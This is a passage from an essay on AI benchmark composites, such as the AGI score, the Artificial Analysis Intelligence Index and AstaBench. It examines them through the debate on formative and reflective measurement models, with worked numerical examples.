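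The weights of a composite are part of its definition, and Reynolds is open about how he chose his. He calls them a starting point, recommends publishing the equal-weight score beside them, and points out that equal weights are also a strong claim. Used this way, the loadings are like an expert's opinion about which abilities matter most. They do not give the total the empirical support that *g* has in humans. Reynolds would eventually add a third term, based on experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI system and measure the effects on the rest. These experiments would be better evidence of an ability's centrality because they would show which abilities depend on which in the systems themselves.

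Reynolds also questions the domain scores. A system might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% in a fresh session tomorrow, but the AGI score would record only the 70%. He proposes retesting after one day, three days and a week, with no text carried over from earlier sessions. Domain scores would then be narrower and more useful, because they would measure only abilities that last.

### An index built from work tasks

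Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. It calls the index a "composite measure" of capabilities across tasks that reflect how people use AI today. The company chose to weight the four categories equally, at 25% each. The last column of the table shows each evaluation's weight divided by its number of tasks.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Points per task |
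| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: business projects | 15% | 91 | (rating) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business apps | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line tasks | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
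| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research workflows | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset: research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy: factual recall | 10% | 3,000 | 0.003 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 3,000 | 0.002 |
| General | HLE-Diamond: expert questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

One physics problem in CritPt counts as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond. A composite can reasonably give more weight to harder and more realistic work, but a reader would not guess this weighting from the total.

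In six of the evaluations, which make up 70% of the index's weight, the model works as an agent with access to tools. But the index is divided by kind of work, and it has no separate score for agentic capability or separate tests of planning, tool use or error recovery. An agent that fails a coding task loses the same credit whether it failed because it planned badly or because it ignored an error message.

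Most of the evaluations average the results of their tasks. AA-Briefcase is an exception. Artificial Analysis compares pairs of submissions and fits a statistical model in which the better model's underlying strength makes it more likely to win. This is the most reflective part of the index, because it treats the outcomes as effects of something unobserved. The result is an Elo rating, a scale best known from chess, which the company converts with

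(Elo − 500)/2000

and limits to the range from 0 to 1. The best rating at launch was 1,812. With this formula it becomes 0.66 and adds 9.8 points to the total. A full score on this part would require a rating of 2,500, which does not correspond to finishing all the tasks. An index score of 58 is therefore not 58% of any set of tasks.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks are a random sample of the work they represent, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt alone give Opus 5.5's total a standard error of up to 1.3 points. The one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5.5 would do better on similar work outside the index. The effort setting makes a much larger difference than one point, as Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort.

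Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine evaluations, and five other models shared the remaining six. A total can also hide large differences between one model's scores. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

The index changes as models improve. In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond because the leading models had nearly reached its ceiling. CritPt now leaves out 30 of its 70 problems because seven leading models solved them in every attempt. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the remaining 40, and would score about 78% on the full set if it also solved the other 30. These changes help distinguish the top models, but they also change what the composite score measures.

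Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis, the leading model scored 60 on version 4.1 in June, and the leader in October scored 58 on version 5, which does not mean that AI got worse. Artificial Analysis also reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one whose developer lets others download it, grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. Much of that increase presumably comes from the new tests. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models available for download were 26 points behind the leader. For comparisons over time, the company has launched a separate Progress Index on a continuous scale, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on one scale.

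In its methodology, the company calls the index a helpful synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", though it adds that the index may not apply to every use. That is a broader description than the structure of the total supports. The description in the announcement, of capabilities across tasks, better matches how the total is calculated.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, and their weights are more convincing. These indexes use largely the same evaluations but weight each capability by how often it comes up in the profession's tasks. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index and 35% of the index for strategy and operations, a figure that can be disputed by looking at what operations staff actually do. The capability labels call for more caution. HLE-Diamond supplies the "reasoning" score in both the legal index, where the description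 includes interpreting statutes, and the finance index, where it includes valuation, but a model's score on this test is at best indirect evidence of how well it does either task.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) recommends asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who certifies the results, and who may revise it. These are good questions to ask about any composite. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights, runs the tests and decides when to change them. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose their weights, but they let anyone do the grading.

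### Averages of scientific work

Edison Scientific's *LabBench2* has a simpler structure. It tests AI systems on reading literature, interpreting figures and tables, reasoning about experimental protocols, and working with biological sequences. The operator describes each sub-benchmark as "isolating a specific skill", and the total is the mean of the sub-benchmark scores. Because the sub-benchmarks are weighted equally, a kind of work counts for more if the designers divided it into more of them.

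The leaderboard lists only systems that have scores on at least 14 of the 15 sub-benchmarks, because comparisons with less complete results would be misleading. This rule makes sense for a formative total, which loses a part when a score is missing. Even one missing score can change the result. A system that scores 50 on fourteen sub-benchmarks and 20 on the fifteenth has a mean of 48, but if nobody runs the fifteenth and the mean covers only the other fourteen, the mean is 50.

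AstaBench, which covers four categories of scientific work, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Many agents can do only some kinds of task, and Bragg and colleagues could rank only 18 agents across all four categories. An excellent literature-search agent may therefore have no overall score. Ai2, the research institute that runs AstaBench, seems aware that scientists want more than an overall score. AIwire (2025) reported that Ai2 hoped leaderboards for particular tasks would help scientists find agents that suit their needs.

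The categories do not correspond neatly to skills. Ai2's *Literature Understanding Benchmarks* describes one benchmark in which agents find papers matching a description and another in which they write long answers. A third shares its questions with a multiple-choice test, but scores agents on finding papers likely to contain the answers. This measures finding evidence separately from using it, but the single category score combines the two. Because these two tests share questions, one obscure paper could lower both scores.

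In the 2025 results, Ai2's own agent, Asta v0, scored 53.0% overall and the next best agent scored 43.3%. Bragg and colleagues attribute this lead to Asta v0's science-specific design, and add that the agent cost much more to engineer. Because it also uses different language models for different tasks, its score reflects the whole agent and cannot be credited to any one model.

### What type each score is

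A score's type depends on what its items are supposed to measure. Averaging alone doesn't show the type, because a tester can also average the items of a reflective skill. LabBench2 is Type II as its operator describes it, but that description needs evidence that one skill explains the answers within each sub-benchmark. The Artificial Analysis index and AstaBench are closer to Type IV, because each of their parts is a collection of tasks from an area of work.

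The AGI score is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test for the underlying narrow abilities that people have, which suggests reflective measurement at the lowest level. But they award points for passing tasks and add them up at both higher levels, so in practice this score is also closest to Type IV. Reynolds changes the weights but not the type. In every case the upper level is a composite with no disturbance term.

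| Score | Closest type | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI score | IV | GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points on this list in 2025 | GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI |
| Reynolds's weights | IV | GPT-5 scores higher when knowledge and reasoning count for more | GPT-5 had 64% of an educated adult's *g* |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | IV | Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had the highest weighted average at launch | Opus 5.5 was the best model for science |
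| LabBench2 | II, as described | One system has a higher mean across these skills than another | That system can run a research project alone |
| AstaBench | IV | Asta v0 had the highest overall score in the 2025 results | The language models in Asta v0 are the best at science |

Opus 5.5 is a clear example of the risk, because GPT-6 Astra beat it on both of the index's science evaluations. The claim about being 57% of the way to AGI fails for another reason. The score's points are not units of distance, so we can't infer that the last 43 will take as much work as the first 43 did.

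The ranking of GPT-5 above GPT-4 is more reliable than the AGI totals. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. Someone who rejects both the equal weights and Reynolds's can still accept that ranking, provided they accept the domain scores.

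## Objections to the formative upper level

Every score in the last section is a sum of its parts, and many measurement specialists doubt that such a sum measures anything. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018), which is itself critical of formative measurement, reports that most authors now reject it. The critics were mainly concerned with marketing and management research, but their arguments apply to any Type II capability because its upper level is formative.

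### Parts, causes and measures

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues that researchers should abandon formative measurement, which he had earlier considered potentially viable. His central argument is about causation:

1. A measure is a score that somebody has collected, such as the income a person reports on a form.
2. A cause and its effect must be distinct things.
3. If a construct consists of its measures, it is not distinct from them, so they cannot cause it.
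4. If a construct is distinct from its measures, they still do not cause it. A person's earnings may affect their social status, but the number they write on the form does not.
5. Either way, measures do not cause constructs, as formative models imply.

Edwards argues that adding a disturbance does not help, because it represents unknown aspects of the construct, and unknown aspects cannot contribute to what the construct means.

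A Type II model avoids the problem in step 4 because its upper level combines the skills themselves, not the item scores. Edwards recommends replacing ordinary formative models with this structure because it allows for measurement error in each part. But he requires the general construct to have reflective measures of its own. For overall job satisfaction, a researcher could ask people whether they agree that "In general, I am satisfied with my job". For scientific capability, a researcher might use a set of whole research projects, scored separately from the four skills. If the construct is only a combination of its parts, Edwards would remove it from the model and relate the parts directly to the outcomes.

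A developer therefore has to decide whether scientific capability is something beyond the four skills. If it is, a list of its causes does not identify it. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue that causal indicators do not constrain a latent variable enough to identify it uniquely, so researchers also need to observe its effects. For example, the amounts of beer, wine and spirits people drink could be formative indicators of alcohol consumption or of calorie intake. Similarly, literature use, data analysis and coding could contribute to scientific capability or to market research capability.

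If scientific capability is only a composite of the four skills, step 3 is correct and the developer can accept it. Similarly, rent is part of a household's total spending and does not cause it, but the total is still a real amount of money. The developer does lose a form of explanation. "This system writes good code because it has strong scientific capability" is circular if coding is part of the capability. "It does well on research projects because it has strong scientific capability" can only mean that one or more of the four skills helped.

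Edwards also objects that a total is ambiguous. He compares it to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. A middling rating could mean the employee is average at all three, or excellent at one and poor at another. Survey designers would split the question into three, and Edwards thinks adding up the three answers brings the ambiguity back.

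The comparison with a question that asks about three things at once is fair if a developer publishes only the total. But the developer also has the separate scores and can publish them beside the total, whereas nobody can recover three ratings from a single answer to such a question.

Edwards also argues that weak correlations between measures do not show that the measures are formative, as some researchers conclude, because the measures may be badly written reflective items. Likewise, if the parts of a benchmark suite correlate weakly, they may test different skills, or some of them may be poor tests.

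### One name for several constructs

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, describe a problem that arises when a researcher estimates the weights from data. The meaning the researcher gave an unobserved variable by defining it doesn't match its meaning in the estimated model. They call this mismatch interpretational confounding, a term the sociologist Ronald Burt had used for it in 1976.

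A formative latent variable needs outcomes, and its estimated weights are the ones that best predict the outcomes the researcher has chosen. Different outcomes may produce different weights, and therefore a different combination of skills. Two researchers can thus use the same name and the same four skills but study different constructs.

Suppose two groups estimate the weights of the skills that make up scientific capability. One uses the quality of literature reviews as its outcome, and the other uses success in replicating published experiments. The table shows invented weights for each group, rescaled to add up to 1, and the skill scores of two systems.

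| | Literature use | Data analysis | Coding | Experimental design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights from literature reviews | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weights from replications | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| System F's scores | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| System G's scores | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The group that studies literature reviews gives F a scientific capability score of 70 and G a score of 50. The group that studies replications gives F 50 and G 70. Both groups may have estimated their weights correctly, but they disagree about which system has more "scientific capability".

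Such disagreements are more common when the skills are weakly correlated. If all four skills have equal variances and are uncorrelated across systems, the two groups' scores correlate at only 0.40. If every pair of skills correlates at 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.94, and the groups would rank most systems similarly. The scores would still mean different things, and the difference would show in a system trained to be good at coding and bad at using literature.

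Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, give a real example with data on 331 films. The construct is "personnel attractiveness", and its formative indicators are the power of a film's stars, director and producer. Franke and colleagues estimated the weights several times, using a different pair of outcomes each time:

| Pair of outcomes | Star power | Director power | Producer power |
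| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cinema screens in the first and second weeks | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Professional reviews and viewer ratings | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Short-term and long-term box office | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Star power matters most for the number of screens, but has no clear effect on the ratings. The model fits the data in all three rows, so a researcher who used only one pair of outcomes would have no reason to suspect a problem. Franke and colleagues interpret the construct differently from row to row, as the resources of the film's investors for the number of screens and as popularity, reputation or quality for the ratings.

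These weights are imprecise, and the three indicators explain only 2% to 8% of the variance in the construct. Some of the variation between rows is probably noise. But the weight for star power is more than three standard errors above zero in the first row and slightly below zero in the second, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the particular model is at fault. If a single latent variable carried the effects of the four skills to both literature reviews and replications, the two groups would have found the same relative weights, apart from sampling error. On this view, the difference in their weights is useful evidence that there is no such variable.

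Bollen and Bauldry later suggested that Howell and colleagues had been discussing composites, while Bollen had been discussing formative latent variables. Changing weights indicate a problem only for formative latent variables.

This seems right in theory, but the warning only helps researchers who look at more than one kind of outcome. A developer who chooses weights to predict one outcome and calls the result "scientific capability" will never see the weights change.

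### The same proportions for every outcome

Franke and colleagues show exactly how the weights have to agree. Suppose skill j has the weight γⱼ in scientific capability, and the capability affects two outcomes with strengths β₁ and β₂. If the skills affect the outcomes only through the capability, the effect of skill j is γⱼβ₁ on the first outcome and γⱼβ₂ on the second. The effect of coding (skill 3) relative to literature use (skill 1) is then

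γ₃β₁ / γ₁β₁ = γ₃β₂ / γ₁β₂ = γ₃ / γ₁

Both β's cancel, so the ratio of two skills' effects must be the same for everything that scientific capability affects (the proportionality constraint). For example, if coding has twice the effect of literature use on research quality, it must also have twice the effect on the share of reproducible findings.

Treating scientific ability as a formative combination of skills assumes that the skills have the same relative importance for every outcome, which is a strong claim about scientific work. Coding probably matters more than literature use for replicating a computational experiment, and less for noticing that somebody has already answered a question. Socioeconomic status has the same problem. Franke and colleagues note that its components tend to have disproportionate effects on other variables, as income and education did in the 2016 election.

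#### Testing the constraint

With four skills and two outcomes, there are eight effects to estimate. A model with a single capability explains them with five numbers: the four relative weights and the ratio β₂/β₁. That leaves three ways for the data to contradict the model.

A simple check compares two skills at a time. Suppose coding has an effect of 0.4 on research quality and 0.2 on reproducibility, while literature use has effects of 0.2 and 0.4. Under proportionality, these cross-products should be equal:

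(0.4 × 0.4) − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.12

The difference should be zero apart from sampling error, which depends mainly on the number of systems. If there are only these two skills, they are uncorrelated, and all variables are standardised, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 with 100 systems and 0.12 with 25. A test with 25 systems could not reliably detect that the two skills had swapped places, and correlated skills would make the test weaker. AstaBench could rank only 18 agents across all its categories, so a developer who found no violation of proportionality in a sample of that size would have learned very little.

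Structural equation software can test all the constraints together. Franke and colleagues illustrate this with survey data on corporate citizenship, which is how well companies meet their responsibilities to the people they affect. They treated economic, legal and philanthropic citizenship as formative indicators, and customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment as outcomes.

The data departed from the model more than chance would easily explain, although all three indicators had significant weights and one common index of fit was 0.98 out of 1. The chi-square statistic, which measures this departure, was 15.62 with 6 degrees of freedom. If the model were correct, a departure at least that large would arise by chance only about 1.6% of the time.

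Franke and colleagues then let economic citizenship affect each outcome directly, outside the construct. The chi-square statistic fell to 3.36 with 4 degrees of freedom, which is well within the range of chance. Multiplying the estimates along each path gives the effects in the revised model:

| | Customer loyalty | Business performance | Employee commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic citizenship | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
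| Legal citizenship | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Philanthropic citizenship | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Legal and philanthropic citizenship have much larger effects on employee commitment than on business performance. Economic citizenship shows the opposite pattern, so no single variable can represent the effects of all three.

#### Easy passes and informative failures

Passing this test is also weak evidence for a construct if the two outcomes are nearly the same thing, because any set of predictors will then affect them in similar proportions. In the film data, the outcomes in each of the three pairs that fitted the model correlated at 0.83 or more. A fourth pair, rentals on VHS and DVD, correlated at only 0.56 and failed the test, because star power helped DVD rentals but not VHS rentals. When Franke and colleagues put all eight outcomes into one model, the fit was very poor. A developer who wants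 to test scientific capability should therefore choose outcomes that differ, such as the quality of a literature review and the success of a replication, rather than two sets of quality ratings for the same papers.

Franke and colleagues reject the obvious way to repair a model after a failure, which is to keep the indicator as part of the construct and add a direct arrow from it to an outcome. The construct's effect would then be its effect with part of the construct held constant, which they regard as logically inconsistent.

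The researcher could instead remove the offending part, as Franke and colleagues did with economic citizenship. But the definition behind their survey explicitly included economic responsibilities, so the remaining construct no longer matches that definition. A developer who removed coding from scientific capability for this reason would have the same problem. The researcher could also split the construct in two, perhaps into capabilities for theoretical and computational research, or keep all the parts and treat the total as a composite, giving up the claim that the total carries the effects of its parts.

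Whether an indicator meets the proportionality constraint can also depend on which outcomes are in the model. In data from 204 business-school graduates, Franke and colleagues used characteristics of people's jobs as formative indicators of "job perceptions". Autonomy met the constraint when the outcomes were job satisfaction and liking one's supervisor. It no longer did when they added the intention to leave the job, because autonomy reduced that intention less than the model implied. Franke and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose the outcomes as part of defining the construct. For scientific capability, researchers would need to state from the start which kinds of scientific success the capability should explain, and why the skills should contribute to all of them in the same proportions.

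### Causes that act on a total

The objections so far concern a capability's effects. Another concerns its causes, such as a training method or more computing power. Cadogan and Lee (2013) argue in *Improper use of formative endogenous variables* that researchers should model these causes at the level of the indicators, which in a Type II model are the skills.

Critics argue that a training method can change the composite only by changing at least one of the skills, and that many different sets of skill changes produce the same change in the composite. They conclude that a study reporting only the composite does not show which skills changed or in which direction, and that a theory about why the composite changed has little to explain.

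Suppose a training method raises coding by 0.6 standard deviations and lowers literature use by 0.6. With weights of 0.25 each, the composite changes by 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. The method would be valuable for a coding assistant and harmful for a literature-search tool, but a developer who looked only at the composite would conclude that it does nothing.

The sign of the effect can also depend on the weights. If coding had a weight of 0.4 and literature use 0.2, the same method would raise the composite by 0.12. If those two weights were reversed, it would lower the composite by 0.12. Whether the method improves scientific capability is therefore undetermined until someone chooses the weights, even though its effects on the skills are definite.

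A positive effect on the composite score can be ambiguous too. A method that raises all four skills by 0.2 and one that raises only experimental design by 0.8 both add 0.2 to an equally weighted composite. The first result might suggest some general improvement in learning, while the second suggests that the training material covered experimental design.

If scientific capability is a formative latent variable, the training method could also affect its disturbance, for example by improving a system's ability to choose questions worth asking, and no skill score would show it. Cadogan and Lee conclude that when a latent variable relies on formative indicators for measurement, researchers can learn about the causes of a composite but not about the causes of the latent variable itself. Outcomes could help to estimate the effect on the disturbance, but only if the training method affects them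 solely through scientific capability. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish that effect from a direct effect on the outcomes.

Rigdon (2014), in *Comment on "Improper use of endogenous formative variables"*, replied that basic mathematics is a simpler way to make the point about composites, and that the bigger problem with the literature on formative measurement is a failure of imagination. The point does follow from simple mathematics, so it is hard to dispute.

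The recommendation is also practical. *Cadogan & Lee's (2010) Suggestion for Measuring Endogenous Formative Variables* tested an earlier version of it on the development of customer relationship management systems. The study used partial least squares to estimate how various causes affected each dimension of a formative construct, and found the approach useful.

Despite these objections, a claim about an effect on the total can still be true. If a buyer values coding and literature use equally, a method that improves one and worsens the other by the same amount leaves the buyer no better or worse off. The total effect measures the change in value for that buyer. It does not explain how the training worked, and it is a poor guide for a buyer with other priorities.

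### The defence of causal indicators

*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven common criticisms of these indicators. Critics say that a construct with formative indicators does not exist independently of them, that the indicators are causes rather than measures, and that they give the construct several dimensions, which the critics consider a liability. Critics also say that the indicators invite interpretational confounding and fail the proportionality constraint. The last two criticisms are that researchers unrealistically assume the indicators are free of error, and that researchers should set the indicators' coefficients in advance.

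#### Two kinds of formative indicator

Bollen and Diamantopoulos think much of the criticism confuses the causal indicators of a formative latent variable with the parts of a composite. A proof that a composite does not exist apart from its parts does not apply to a latent variable that depends on causal indicators.

In Bollen and Bauldry's health example, a hospital stay may affect how healthy people think they are. People have that perception whether or not a researcher asks about the stay, so perceived health does not consist of its indicators, and Edwards's step 3 does not apply to it. Step 4 does apply, because a record of the stay has no effect on anyone's perception. But researchers can meet that criticism by separating the stay from the record of it, as Type II models separate skills from item scores. This also meets the objection that researchers treat their indicators as free of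 error.

The defence of causal indicators applies to a broad capability only if the capability resembles perceived health. A developer would have to explain what scientific capability is, apart from the four skills, and how the skills cause it. For most leaderboards, nobody has tried to explain this. Their totals are composites, which the defence does not cover.

#### Circular arguments

Bollen and Diamantopoulos also accuse some critics of circular reasoning. Edwards seems open to this charge when he approvingly quotes the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that all measurement procedures assume that an attribute determines the values of its measures. If "measurement" means that, causal indicators are by definition not measures. But causes can still provide evidence about their effects. Someone who knows how much rain fell upstream can estimate the height of a river, and whether to call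 the rainfall a "measure" of that height is largely a question about words.

Rainfall is useful evidence of a river's height because people know what a river's height means and can check their estimates with a gauge. Even if Edwards's definition of measurement is too narrow, his demand for separate measures of the general construct is reasonable, because they would let researchers check how good the evidence is.

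#### Faults that reflective models share

Another part of the defence is that critics present problems common to all indicators as if only formative ones had them. Interpretational confounding is an example. Suppose a developer wants to measure "word-problem ability" reflectively and has one set of word problems, which depends equally on reading and arithmetic. The developer adds two reading tests. The reading tests correlate at 0.64 with each other, and each correlates at 0.5 with the word problems. The loading of each reading test is

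√(0.64 × 0.5 / 0.5) = 0.8

and the loading of the word problems is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The latent variable is really reading ability, since the reading tests have the highest loadings.

A second developer adds two arithmetic tests instead and finds the same three correlations and the same loadings, but the latent variable is arithmetic ability. Both developers call their variable "word-problem ability", and both models fit perfectly, as models with three positively correlated indicators like these always do.

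Fitting all five tests in one model would make the mistake obvious. A single ability with these loadings implies that a reading test and an arithmetic test correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the model fails if the actual correlation is zero. This supports Bollen's view that confounding comes from a wrong model that has been tested against too little data.

Reflective models also have a proportionality constraint. If two coding items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, any outside variable related to them only through coding skill must correlate twice as strongly with the first item as with the second. If a training method helps with the second item more than the first, the reflective model for coding is wrong in the same way as a formative model whose skills violate proportionality.

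Reflective models can have these faults too, but formative models are more prone to them. If a reflective model has enough indicators, researchers can test it without using any outcomes, whereas the meaning of a formative latent variable always depends partly on variables outside its definition. Howell and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible.

That advice is harder to follow for abilities than it may appear. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (2022) says that intelligence researchers have rarely used formative models, which have existed since the 1960s, and suggests that habit is part of the reason. It argues that researchers should test whether an ability is reflective rather than assume it. If scientific capability means the ability to do a range of work, a reflective model would measure a different construct, even if it fit the data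 well.

The two sides may also be closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Cadogan and Lee (2016), in *Distinguishing valid from invalid causal indicator models*, accept that causal indicator models can be valid but argue that the ones researchers typically use are not.

### What remains if the upper level is an index with fixed weights

Several of the objections lose their force if a developer publishes the four skill scores, gives reasons for weighting each at 0.25, and calls the result an index, without claiming that a further ability exists above the skills.

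If researchers specify the weights as part of a formative construct's definition, the choice of outcome cannot change them, so interpretational confounding in its original form disappears. *Problems with formative and higher-order reflective variables* (Lee and Cadogan, 2013) recommends this approach. It conflicts with Bollen and Diamantopoulos's view that the effects of causal indicators are facts for researchers to discover. There is no such conflict for an index, because its weights do not describe effects.

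The same name can still cover different indexes. Two developers could publish different fixed weights under the name "scientific capability", or one developer could change the weights between versions, as Artificial Analysis did between versions 4.1 and 5. Readers can at least see the change and recalculate the scores, which they cannot do when the weights come from someone else's unpublished regression.

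For an index, proportionality affects how useful it is. An index is not assumed to carry the effects of its parts, so a violation cannot refute it. But anyone who uses the index alone to predict several outcomes accepts the constraint when predicting, because the index gives each skill the same relative weight for every outcome. This can make the predictions much less accurate. In the example with literature reviews and replications, suppose the invented weights are the skills' true relative effects and the skills are uncorrelated. An equally weighted index would then capture only 60% of the variance that the four separate scores could explain in either outcome. If all the skills correlated at 0.5, it would capture 88%.

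The developer has already accepted Edwards's argument about parts and causes as a description of the index, which only summarises the four skills. His complaint about ambiguity still applies whenever someone quotes the total without the profile. The developer also cannot use the index to explain research success, or say that it measures a general scientific ability that the skills reflect.

Fixing the weights does not answer Cadogan and Lee's objection. The training method that raises coding by 0.6 and lowers literature use by 0.6 still leaves an equally weighted index unchanged, however openly the developer explains the weights. A study of the method can report the unchanged index, but it also has to report the two changes in skill, because only those show what the training did.

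## The rival model: one general ability above the skills

A developer who chooses the Type I model, with reflective measurement at both levels, assumes that one general ability raises all the skills. This would explain why systems that code well also tend to use literature well, which a developer who publishes an index does not have to explain. AI benchmark scores seem to favour the Type I model, because a single general factor (one statistical dimension) accounts for most of the differences between systems, but this does not settle whether that dimension is an ability.

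### What one general ability predicts

The Type I model restricts how skills correlate in the same way that a reflective model restricts how items correlate. The correlation φ between two skills must be the product of their loadings on the general ability, as long as the parts specific to each skill (uⱼ) are unrelated. With four skills, these three products must therefore be equal, as they must be for four items:

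φ₁₂φ₃₄ = φ₁₃φ₂₄ = φ₁₄φ₂₃

The table shows two invented sets of correlations for the four scientific skills. The first set comes from loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In the second, the skills form two strongly correlated pairs.

| | One general ability | Two close pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literature use and data analysis (φ₁₂) | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Literature use and coding (φ₁₃) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
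| Literature use and experimental design (φ₁₄) | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Data analysis and coding (φ₂₃) | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Data analysis and experimental design (φ₂₄) | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Coding and experimental design (φ₃₄) | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| φ₁₂φ₃₄ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| φ₁₃φ₂₄ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| φ₁₄φ₂₃ | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The skills in the second set correlate more strongly on average (0.60 against 0.56). A developer who checked only whether the skills correlate would take the second set as better evidence of a general ability, although one general ability alone cannot produce its correlations.

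Three skills give no equality to test, because three loadings can reproduce all but extreme sets of three positive correlations. For example, if coding correlated at 0.8 with both data analysis and literature use, and those two correlated at only 0.5, coding would need a loading of √(0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5) = 1.13, which is impossible. With k skills, the model places k(k − 3)/2 restrictions on the correlations, which is two for four skills, five for five and nine for six.

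The equality still holds when skill scores are unreliable, as long as their errors are unrelated. Error multiplies each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. All four skills appear once in each of the three products of correlations, so all three shrink by the same factor. The equality fails when two skills share an error, for example from a common answer format.

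The test also needs many systems. If all four loadings are 0.7, each product should be 0.24. The difference between two products has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 systems and about 0.11 with 25. A small sample could reveal two pairs as closely related as those in the table, but not pairs that are much less closely related.

### What a failed or passed test shows

Both columns of the table are compatible with a Type II model, because a formative upper level does not restrict the correlations among the skills. For the same reason, no such correlations can establish a Type II model, and if the general-ability model fails the test, that only rules out that one alternative.

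Even that rival model can often be modified to fit. Suppose a developer finds the correlations in the second column and adds a link between the specific parts of literature use and experimental design, perhaps because both depend on knowing earlier studies. The modified model fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.89 for data analysis and coding and 0.56 for the other two skills. Another developer instead links the specific parts of data analysis and coding. That model also fits perfectly, but its loadings are 0.89 for literature use and experimental design and 0.56 for data analysis and coding. Both developers keep the general ability but disagree about which skills reflect it most strongly.

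Passing the test is some evidence for a general ability, because the prediction could have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could make the three products equal, and there are several possibilities.

### Whether a general construct can have distinct reflections

Lee and Cadogan reject the rival model in the same article where they recommend fixing the weights of a formative construct in its definition. They argue that higher-order reflective constructs are invalid and that using them damages theory and the growth of knowledge. They recommend other models, including the formative one. Temme and Diamantopoulos (2016), in *Higher-order models with reflective indicators*, report that Lee and Cadogan dismiss these constructs as "misleading", "meaningless" and "needless".

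Reflective indicators should be interchangeable, but a developer separates coding from literature use because one cannot stand in for the other. If the skills are distinct, they seem to be parts of a broad capability rather than several measures of one general ability, which suggests an argument for the formative model.

The argument does not account for distinct things having a common cause. An infection can produce both a fever and a cough. The symptoms differ, and a doctor may treat them separately, but each is evidence of the infection. Skills could likewise be interchangeable as evidence about a general ability while differing in everything else. The model represents those differences with the term uⱼ.

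Temme and Diamantopoulos conclude that the case against higher-order factor models is fundamentally flawed, both conceptually and statistically. They add that nobody should distrust a finding merely because it comes from such a model. Diamantopoulos also defended causal indicators with Bollen, so he accepts both reflective and formative upper levels.

The defenders have the better case on validity. The model places nine testable restrictions on the correlations among six skills, and if it fits, six loadings replace fifteen correlations. "Misleading" is a fairer criticism when a developer reports only the general score. A skill with a loading of 0.7 shares 49% of its variance with the general ability, and the score leaves out the other 51%.

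The dispute resumed in tourism research. Mikulić (2022), in *Fallacy of higher-order reflective constructs*, argues that there is no sound rationale for scales that are reflective at the highest level or at several levels. Santos (2022) replied within months in *On the validity and meaningfulness of higher-order reflective constructs*. Meanwhile, statisticians continue to develop the method. Asparouhov and Muthén (2026), in *A note on second-order EFA*, revise how analysts should estimate and interpret one version of it, and what they should expect from it. They consider the corrected version a serious alternative to models with highly correlated factors. A developer who uses it must still explain what the general ability is.

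### Human intelligence as an index

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether IQ reflects one general ability. Many attribute the positive correlations among cognitive tests to such an ability, *g*. But a general factor follows mathematically from the positive correlations, so finding one adds no evidence that the ability exists.

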